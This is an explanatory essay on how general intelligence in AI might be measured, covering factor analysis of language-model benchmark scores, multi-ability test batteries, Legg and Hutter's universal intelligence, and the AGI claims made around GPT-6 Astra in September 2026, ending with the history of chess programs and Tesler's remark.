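Suppose that scores on a puzzle test have a correlation of 0.7 with *g*, and scores on a vocabulary test have a correlation of 0.8. (Statisticians call these correlations loadings.) If the two tests have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. If scores also follow a bell curve, we would expect someone who does better than 84% of people on the puzzles to do better than about 71% on vocabulary, even though the puzzles contain no words.

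This is a good answer to Recht's complaint that ARC-AGI is "so specific and weird". Asking someone to tell two musical notes apart is also a specific and weird way to assess a future classicist. There is some evidence for the principle in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which independently designed test batteries produced versions of *g* that correlated above 0.95. Whether the principle also holds for machines depends on how their scores on different tests are related.

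### How to find a common factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each person or model and a column for each test. They rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted average of the columns, called the first component, that preserves as much of the difference between rows as possible. If every test puts the rows in the same order with the same gaps, one number per row is enough to reconstruct the table, and the first component accounts for 100% of the variance.

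If all pairs of tests have the same correlation *r*, the first component's share for *k* tests is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

If every pair among five tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in standardized scores. With five unrelated tests it still explains 20%, so the percentage means little unless we know how many tests there were.

Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it divides each score into a part that depends on shared factors and a remainder that belongs to the test alone. The remainder includes luck and quirks such as a confusing answer format. Principal component analysis in effect assumes no such remainder, as Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Percentages from different studies aren't always comparable, because some studies report a factor's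 share of all the variance and others report its share of only the variance that the tests have in common.

Neither method can show why the scores are correlated. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause, such as a single capacity in the brain that makes people better at everything. Almost everyone accepts *g* as a summary, but psychologists have proposed at least two ways the correlations could arise without a single cause.

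According to the sampling theory, which Godfrey Thomson put forward in 1916, test scores correlate because different tests use some of the same skills. If the mind had 100 small, unrelated skills and each test used 60 of them, chosen at random, two tests would share about 36 skills, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.6 (36/60). A statistician would find a strong common factor in these scores, even though nobody in the example has a general ability.

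The other explanation for these correlations is mutualism, the idea that separate abilities help each other grow. A child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. The two abilities become correlated over the years even if they were unrelated at first.

All three theories fit the positive manifold, but the rival theories matter more for machines than for people. On the sampling theory, an engineer could give a machine the skills that one test uses and no others. On the mutualist theory, an engineer could build in one ability directly, without the years of growth in which it would have helped the others develop. On Spearman's theory, too, a machine could get a high score from the test-specific ability alone.

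### The positive manifold in language models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models and removed those that seemed too similar to others, leaving 591. They compared these models' public results on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and common sense. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In people, a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

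The comparison with people somewhat overstates how strongly the models' scores correlate. Many of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck affected the scores less than it does in human testing. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those psychologists give to people, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Three sets of knowledge questions had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99, so they were hardly separate tests.

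Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and said it is unclear whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, which is roughly what a model has absorbed in training. (Krakauer reports that they settled on achievement, but they did not.) If it reflects achievement, the factor shows that models which learned more from their training text do better on what that text covered. It would not be evidence that they learn new things efficiently, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

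Newer studies find the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026. Across 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and the average correlation was 0.79. (A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.)

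Zhu also tested the prediction directly, using the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with software tools. Zhu hid the scores on one of these at a time and predicted them from each model's average on the other eleven benchmarks. The average accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, compared with 46% for release date and information about the model's scale. But the eleven always included the other three work-related benchmarks, so we don't know how well academic tests alone would have predicted the scores.

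This result is compatible with the low pass rates on complete legal tasks, because models can rank in almost the same order on a realistic benchmark as on an exam even when the benchmark is far harder for all of them.

Some correlations are also weaker than the averages suggest. Kearns analysed 19 kinds of language puzzle and found correlations as high as 0.93, between two tasks that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects, but only 0.11 between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability number predicts most benchmark scores well, but also describes an analysis with a second component, which its discoverer called "Claudiness". Models that score high on this component are good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

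Single questions are less informative than whole tests. *BenchScope* (2026) found that the first component accounted for only 16.5% of the variance across the individual problems in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. We should expect a lower figure for single problems than for whole tests, because luck affects one answer more than a total. Still, a model that solves one programming problem may well fail another.

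### Is the common factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that the common factor peaked around 2023 and has since declined, as developers began to specialise their models. His data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but most models lack scores on most benchmarks. For the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. When he divided the models into periods and used four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 80% in the following months, and to 64% from September 2024.

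The last figure, 64%, comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. In his simulations, he shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real correlation, and the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen by chance more often. The 64% is therefore not evidence that the factor weakened, since four models could easily produce it whether the tests were strongly related or unrelated.

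The earlier fall in correlation was measured on eight models in one period and seven in the next. It may be real, but specialisation isn't the only possible cause. By 2024, the leading models were nearing full marks on some of these benchmarks, and correlations shrink when scores are bunched together, just as the LSAT predicts grades less well within a law school than among all its applicants.

After Krakauer removed the common factor from the scores, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But removing the factor would itself produce much of this pattern. All five tests count about equally in the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another, and with five tests this alone produces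 an average correlation of about −0.25. Some pairs are further from that value, such as school arithmetic and graduate-level science at −0.80, and may reflect real specialisation.

### Why models might rise together

Language models' scores on different tests must rise together even if the abilities tested don't affect each other, because developers improve many things at once and each generation does better on nearly every test. Similarly, newer phones have better cameras and more storage, so camera quality would predict storage very well across twenty years of phones, although neither affects the other. In Zhu's data, the release date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor.

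Researchers can remove the effect of release date by predicting each score from it and analysing how far the model falls above or below that prediction. When Krakauer did this for his 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests was still positively correlated. Zhu found that the leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true fall could be zero or twice as large. So models that score higher on one test than their release date predicts tend to do so on others. The adjustment may remove too much, since some of the change over time is real improvement in ability.

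Kearns suspects that the common factor mainly reflects model size. An ordinary factor analysis of 4,395 models' scores on the 19 language puzzles produced one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. Many of the models were small, and those with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and scores rise along an S-shaped curve as the abilities improve. The dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%, and Kearns concluded that the general factor was "illusory".

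His results don't quite support this. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve rather than size apparently split the dominant factor. When he adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found in people. His method predicted scores on hidden tasks with a smaller average error than an existing method based on principal components, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

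The factor could still be a general ability even if it correlates with model size. If making a model larger improves its performance on everything, size is one cause of that ability. Ilić and Gignac, who found a similar link with size, compare it to evidence that animals with more densely packed neurons tend to have greater cognitive abilities.

Two other explanations are more damaging, and adjusting for date or size doesn't remove them. Language models learn from much of the same text, but a company that collects better text may improve its model on every subject the text covers. And a company with the money to prepare its model for one famous benchmark will probably prepare it for the others. Its model would then score higher than its rivals on all of them, but the advantage might disappear on a test nobody had prepared for.

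### A strong factor and a row of zeros

The common factor can be as strong as possible even if the models completely lack an important ability. Here are some invented scores for three models:

| Model | Law | Mathematics | Programming | Unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 60 | 0 |

The first three tests are perfectly correlated, and one factor accounts for all the differences between the models. But none of the models can play an unfamiliar game, so the correlation doesn't show that they have a powerful general ability or that C has the most of it.

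The analysis misses this because correlations depend on differences between models. All three models have the same score on the games, so the correlation with any other test is undefined (the formula would divide by zero), and a researcher would normally leave the column out. If all three had scored 90 on the games instead, the factor would be the same. Taking ten points off every mathematics score wouldn't change it either. The factor only shows how the models compare with each other, so we have to look at the scores themselves to see how much the models can do.

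Gignac and another colleague have proposed using "AGI" for the positive manifold itself, at any level of ability. That follows Spearman's sense of general intelligence, but it is an odd usage if "general" means competent across many tasks. The models in Ilić and Gignac's study averaged only about 49% correct across the tests, and a population of even weaker models could have an equally strong general factor.

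Real results resembled the invented table in March 2026, when the leading models did well on tests of law, science and programming but failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3. Nobody could have predicted this from the correlations among older benchmarks. Later models have done much better, so ARC-AGI-3 scores now differ enough to rank models, and the ranking may turn out to match those on other benchmarks. Researchers would need new data to establish that.

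### From many models to one

A pattern across many models may also fail to hold within one. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but a typist who tries to go faster usually makes more mistakes. Similarly, models that are better at programming may also be better at mathematics, but training a particular model on programming won't necessarily improve its mathematics. If a developer raises a model's score by preparing it for one test, the correlation gives us no reason to expect its other scores to rise.

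The prediction also depends on the model being similar to those in the study. Cognizant's small model did well on the first version of ARC-AGI, but it can't read a sentence, so its puzzle score is no reason to expect it to do well on the LSAT. The indifference of the indicator fails for a model like this because its score comes almost entirely from an ability specific to the test.

The prediction is better supported for an ordinary large language model. If all we know about a new model is that it did very well on a mathematics benchmark, we should expect it to do better than most other models on programming and science questions. A specific test can therefore provide some evidence of breadth. But a model could do better than most others and still fail most of the tasks, and the evidence doesn't extend to abilities that no test in the comparison required.

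## Can a battery of tests do what a single test cannot?

A battery of tests can provide much stronger evidence of general intelligence than any of its tests alone, because it checks abilities that we would have to assume from a single score. It still can't prove general intelligence, since every finite battery leaves out some tasks. Researchers have tried to avoid that limit by defining intelligence over all possible tasks or by keeping the list of tasks open-ended, but nobody can finish such a test.

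A battery adds more evidence when its tests differ more. On the imaginary test that is easy to game, 90% of general systems and 60% of other systems pass, so one pass raises the probability of general intelligence from 10% to 14%. Suppose there are ten such tests and that, within each group, passing one makes a system no more likely to pass another. The likelihood ratios then multiply to 1.5^10, or about 58, and passing all ten raises the probability to about 86%. But if every system that passes one test passes them all, passing the other nine leaves the probability at 14%.

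Language models' scores on existing benchmarks are strongly correlated, so ten academic exams would provide less evidence of general intelligence than ten independent tests. Asking a model what it discussed with someone last week would probably add more evidence than an eleventh exam.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its battery of tests is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of factor analysis of mental tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and those into many narrow ones.

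The battery covers ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, so a perfect score is 100%. Each ability's points are split among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know and believe, one for planning, and one for working out a sorting rule from feedback. GPT-5 got seven of these ten points, losing two on induction and one on the sorting rule.

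| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, which the battery tests by asking for things like a shopping list or the plot of a film from last weekend. A mathematics exam could not have revealed that weakness. The score for each ability is also capped, so a model can't make up for a poor memory by being superhuman at mathematics.

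This battery is a set of task descriptions with examples, whereas most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions. Graders can use the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise them to rephrase questions or write similar ones in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This makes the battery harder to game, but two graders may give the same model different scores. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

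### Averages and bottlenecks

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine of the abilities and zero on the tenth. Its average is 81%, which sounds close to AGI, even if the zero is for long-term memory and the system forgets every conversation as soon as it ends. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a high average can hide a failure like this, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the average.

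The geometric mean treats the same system very differently. To calculate it, we multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a measure of general intelligence should be closer to this, because a complete failure in one essential ability limits what a system can do with the others. He uses a family of averages that includes both kinds:

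((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on *n* abilities, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. For the system with nine scores of 90%, the result is 81% when *p* is 1, 72.9% when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 0 or less.

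Fourati's coherence-based measure averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives the imaginary system a score of about a third. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

The measure exposes uneven abilities, but it also has problems. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, so his table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% when the true value is zero. Because only one of the ten scores is zero, a replacement a thousand times larger would double that figure. The average over all values of *p* is much less sensitive to this choice. A small improvement in the weakest ability can also raise the geometric mean sharply. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, while its true geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

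Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 scores of 10% to 18% than its ordinary average is. This is weak support, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. There is no reason it should match the percentage of general intelligence a system has.

The assumption about essential abilities is also doubtful. A blind mathematician would get no points for visual processing, so her geometric mean would be zero however well she did at everything else. Yet she plainly has general intelligence, and she has found other ways to do most of what sighted people do with their eyes. An ability is essential only if a system can't work around its absence, and we can't determine that from the ten scores alone.

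### Workarounds and missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A language model can make up for its lack of long-term memory by keeping a very long record of recent text in view, or for its unreliable recall of facts by searching the web. They argue that these workarounds give a "brittle illusion of general capability", because re-reading a long record takes a lot of computation and won't scale to tasks that take weeks.

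It is hard to decide which methods are contortions. People keep diaries and look things up too. Models also write out their reasoning step by step to solve problems they would get wrong if they answered at once, and they lose no marks for this in the battery. The resources a method uses don't determine whether it is a contortion, since a system can have an ability and use it inefficiently.

If general intelligence means breadth of competence, it would be better to give the system a task that takes weeks and see whether it succeeds. No rule against notes is needed, because the system will fail if its notes are inadequate. But if general intelligence means efficient learning, Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case, because a system that has to reread everything for each task hasn't retained much.

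Using human psychology to choose the abilities creates another problem. Factor analysis picks up only differences between people, so it would miss anything that all healthy adults can do equally well, and a machine might lack one of those abilities. For example, it is reasonable to test whether a machine can tell its own instructions from a sentence in the document it is reading, though nobody needs to test an accountant for this.

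Researchers also disagree about which abilities belong on the list. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, proposed another set of ten abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Their list includes attention and social cognition as separate abilities, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several abilities. Both lists are sensible, but a system could rank higher on one than on the other.

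The standard may also be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than a college degree requires. Their sample questions cover calculus, the Congress of Vienna and Iran's Guardian Council. A tenth of the score is for speed, including how quickly the system can draw circles with a mouse. Many generally intelligent people would score below 100%, so a machine that does may be generally intelligent too.

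The specificity objection therefore still partly applies to a battery. A narrow system is much less likely to pass a battery than a single test, but a developer could prepare a system for each of the battery's tasks. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain that people who say AGI is here mistake good performance on benchmarks, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. The two papers are compatible, because a battery can show that a system lacks some abilities even if a high score doesn't prove that it has them all.

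### All possible tasks at once

Nobody could complain that a test was too specific if it contained every possible task. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of this kind, which they called universal intelligence. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the person or machine whose intelligence we want to measure.
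- μ (mu) is an environment. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, as a chess program does if it rewards the agent for winning.
- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the results for every environment a computer program could describe, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
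- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a five-bit description has a weight of 1/32 and one with a twelve-bit description has a weight of 1/4,096. An agent that earned a tenth of the reward in the simpler environment and nothing in the more complex one would score 1/320. That is about 13 times the score of an agent that earned the full reward in the more complex environment and nothing in the simpler one.

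The weights keep the total finite even though there are infinitely many environments. They also reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will tend to do well in simple environments.

This definition of general intelligence is explicit, and it includes the distribution over tasks that Majumdar found missing from most claims about AGI. But nobody can calculate the score. To be certain that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether they will eventually stop with the right answer or run forever. Even if we knew all the weights, we couldn't test an agent in infinitely many environments.

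The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language we write the descriptions in. In most languages, a chess program takes thousands of bits. But we could invent a language in which one short command means "play chess", and chess would then have one of the largest weights. Someone else could do the same for cooking, so the two judges who disagreed earlier about chess and cooking could keep disagreeing just by choosing different languages.

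Switching languages can change the complexity of any environment by at most the fixed length of a program that translates one language into the other. The usual reply is therefore that the choice matters only up to a constant. But if the translator is 1,000 bits long, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2^1,000, which is more than enough to reverse a ranking. We can reduce the problem by choosing a simple, natural language, but then we need to agree on which languages are natural.

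Even with an agreed language, the weights wouldn't match what most people mean by general intelligence. A program that simulated a law firm, with its clients and their documents, would be extremely long, so doing legal work well in that simulation would add almost nothing to the score.

Researchers can still borrow the idea for practical tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) mentions one by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, in which a program generates interactive environments and the tester sees how well the agent adapts. Since the tester can draw these environments at random, the results support conclusions about all the environments the program could generate, but about nothing else. The specificity objection therefore applies to the practical test too.

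### A list that never closes

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that we will have AGI once nobody can think of a problem that people can solve but AI can't. He offered this as an alternative to ARC Prize's definition, which is based on learning efficiency.

This criterion deals with the specificity objection better than a fixed battery does. If a critic thinks the tests so far are too narrow, she can add one of her own. Developers can't prepare for tests that nobody has written yet. People who add tests can also look for a machine's weaknesses, which may expose a narrow system faster than random questions would.

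Nobody can ever confirm that a machine meets this criterion. A single failure would refute the claim, but success on a thousand problems can't rule out a failure on the next. Suppose we draw 300 problems at random from everything people can do, and a machine solves them all. We could be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such problems. Testing it on more problems would lower that figure, but never to zero, which is what the criterion requires.

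This is less serious than it sounds, because scientists accept many general claims that they can't conclusively confirm. A long, determined search that finds nothing is good evidence that there is little to find. But Kamradt's wording refers only to the problems we can come up with, so if everyone got bored and stopped looking, the machine would pass without having improved. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how hard people have looked for problems.

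The criterion must also specify which humans the machine is compared with. When ARC Prize tested 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, the average score was 66%, but the combined answers of five to ten people included a correct solution to every puzzle. A machine that scored 80% would beat the average person but still miss puzzles that someone in a small group could solve. If it had to match the best person at each task, it would have to do better overall than any individual human ever has.

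Kamradt's criterion may also exclude machines that are generally intelligent. Dogs can follow scents that people can't detect, but we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. Similarly, a machine that could learn almost everything people can would fail the criterion as long as it had one strange gap, even if it were more capable than any person in most other ways. The criterion therefore works better as a very demanding sufficient condition for general intelligence than as a necessary one.

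### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Huang declared on X that AGI had arrived and noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

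Both men have a financial interest in the claim. Huang had also said something similar in March, according to Fortune. The leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 that month, so his repeating the claim in September is weak evidence about Astra.

The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, looked at the evidence a few days later. It noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra's results with many tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to ARC-AGI.

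Astra's results were strong but uneven. Besides its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the better harness, OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society regards these results as evidence about several suggested components of general intelligence. Astra had not been tested on others. For the imitation game, the comparison had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

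Some of the older proposals require a body. In the coffee test, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. A language model without a robot can't do this, but it isn't clear that failing shows a lack of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills for that reason.

The AGI Society also points out that a company's systems can have a broad range of abilities between them without any one system being general. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for a famous open problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An unreleased and more capable model had produced the proof, while Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. If one system finds proofs and another plays games, it doesn't follow that either can do both.

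By the three standards above, the case for AGI in September was incomplete. Nobody can calculate Astra's universal intelligence. Astra would probably still lose points for long-term memory on the Hendrycks battery. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* observes that Astra lost what it had learned during the ARC-AGI-3 games when the run ended. Astra also failed many tasks on the other benchmarks, but under Kamradt's criterion, each failure counts against it only if people can do the task. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh as saying that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

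Forrester, a consultancy, nevertheless concluded that AGI had arrived. To its credit, it had published its criteria in August 2025, before anyone could have fitted them to Astra. It asked for software that learns new skills, builds tools and collaborates, but in the first of its four stages, the software only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system limited to one domain is an odd example of general intelligence, so Forrester's conclusion results mostly from where it set the threshold.

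### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus replied to Huang within hours. According to Forrester, he said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the announcement an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also pointed to a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, had agreed on in December 2024.

The list is part of a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if AI could do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and that Brundage would give $20,000 if it could not. They describe the tasks as follows:

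- Four are things that one might expect of ordinary adults: following the plot of a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify.

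The rules deal with several weaknesses of ordinary batteries. They don't allow ten completely separate systems to divide the tasks. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but only with modest resources, and Marcus and Brundage suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges, who can consult anyone, will decide whether each task has been done and may also consider how general the successful systems are.

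Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. They are probably right, since it's hard to imagine a narrow system that could do so many different things. But a failure would show much less, because hardly any human could do eight. The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a machine that did everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would still need two of the hardest four.

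In this respect the list resembles the extremely hard test imagined earlier, on which passing was strong evidence but failing meant little. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The list's history supports this, since Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two of Marcus's essays, one about AGI and the other about matching leading humans.

Marcus, a party to the bet rather than a judge, estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The two tasks closest to Astra's known results are the video games and the mathematical proofs, but it is unclear whether Astra meets either criterion. The ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than most commercial ones, and the proof task requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics.

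If Marcus was right, Astra fell far short of providing the strong evidence that he and Brundage had asked for. Falling short isn't strong evidence that Astra lacked general intelligence, because most people would fail the same test.

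## Is general intelligence whatever machines cannot yet do?

"General intelligence" does not mean whatever machines cannot yet do, although people sometimes talk as if it did. Critics have often stopped counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it. They mostly had good reason in the cases of chess, the Turing test and the language puzzles called Winograd schemas, because the results showed that each test was a poor guide to wider abilities. The idea of general intelligence changed much less than the tests did.

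### What Tesler said

The escape version of the undefinability objection is that general intelligence is whatever escapes every description. Much of the idea's appeal comes from a remark the computer scientist Larry Tesler made in about 1970. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler corrects this in his *CV* to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

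The misquotation is about a field of research. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an odd paradox that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Software that reads printed text was once an AI project and is now ordinary office equipment. Software can stop being counted as AI in this way without anyone changing their mind about what intelligence is.

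Tesler's actual words are about intelligence itself. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. He was describing how other people think, not proposing his own definition.

The mathematician Claude Shannon had foreseen the habit twenty years earlier in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He wrote that a good chess program would force us either to admit that machines might think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". The word "further" suggests he thought people had already narrowed the concept.

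### Two explanations

Tesler's explanation is that people are protecting a human privilege. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes a similar view to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. At the start of the article, a friend of the author says that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

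The alternative is that when a machine passes a test, people learn that the task can be done without the wider ability they had used it to measure. Sometimes this has plainly happened. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines, written as a student project, that beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, such as filling in the missing number in a series, and could do nothing else. People who denied that it had average human intelligence weren't changing what they meant by intelligence.

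We can often tell which explanation is right if people predicted, before any machine passed the test, what else a machine that passed would be able to do. Dropping the test is reasonable if the machine lacks those other abilities. If it has them and people drop the test anyway, they are probably protecting a view they already held. We can also apply the critics' reasons to people, since a reason for denying that a machine is intelligent is a bad one if it would rule out every human too.

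### Chess

*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) says that skill at chess was long considered a strong sign of general intelligence. The AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", though Ensmenger credits the line to a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase. *ComputerChess History* mentions a prediction, also from 1958, that machines would defeat all humans at chess within ten years, but it took almost forty.

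Hofstadter made the most specific prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", and might turn down a game because they were bored and would rather discuss poetry.

Deep Blue proved him wrong. It used a kind of search that Shannon had outlined in 1950, in which the program looks several moves ahead and scores each resulting position, based partly on the pieces left on the board. Shannon suggested 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn. The program then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always makes the strongest reply. Deep Blue examined about 200 million sequences of moves per second.

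The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the chess program could not answer what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. (It can't, because bishops move diagonally.) Most children who have learned the rules could answer both questions.

Hofstadter had predicted that a program able to win at chess would have wider abilities, but the program that won lacked them. This refuted his belief that winning at chess requires general intelligence. It gave nobody a reason to redefine general intelligence, and a program that could also chat about poetry would still have impressed him more.

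Writing after the 1996 match, which Kasparov won, Davis thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak. He added that this power of abstraction would still matter even if a later program overcame it at chess. A standard stated before the defeat is more credible than one invented afterwards, though this one may still look like an excuse prepared in advance.

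Some of the reactions in 1997 fit Tesler's explanation better. Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted that many people were rushing to declare the machine unintelligent. McDermott, an AI researcher, agreed with them but rejected their usual argument:

1. Deep Blue chooses its moves by searching "blindly" through millions of possibilities, without understanding any of them.
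2. Intelligent behaviour can only come from intelligent steps.
3. Therefore, Deep Blue shows no intelligence at all.

McDermott objected to the second premise, arguing that an explanation of intelligence has to break it down into parts that are not themselves intelligent, or it explains nothing. No single neuron in Kasparov's brain understands chess, so if having unintelligent parts disqualifies Deep Blue, it disqualifies Kasparov too. People who reply that grandmasters don't search the way Deep Blue does are relying on introspection, which reveals little about what a brain does.

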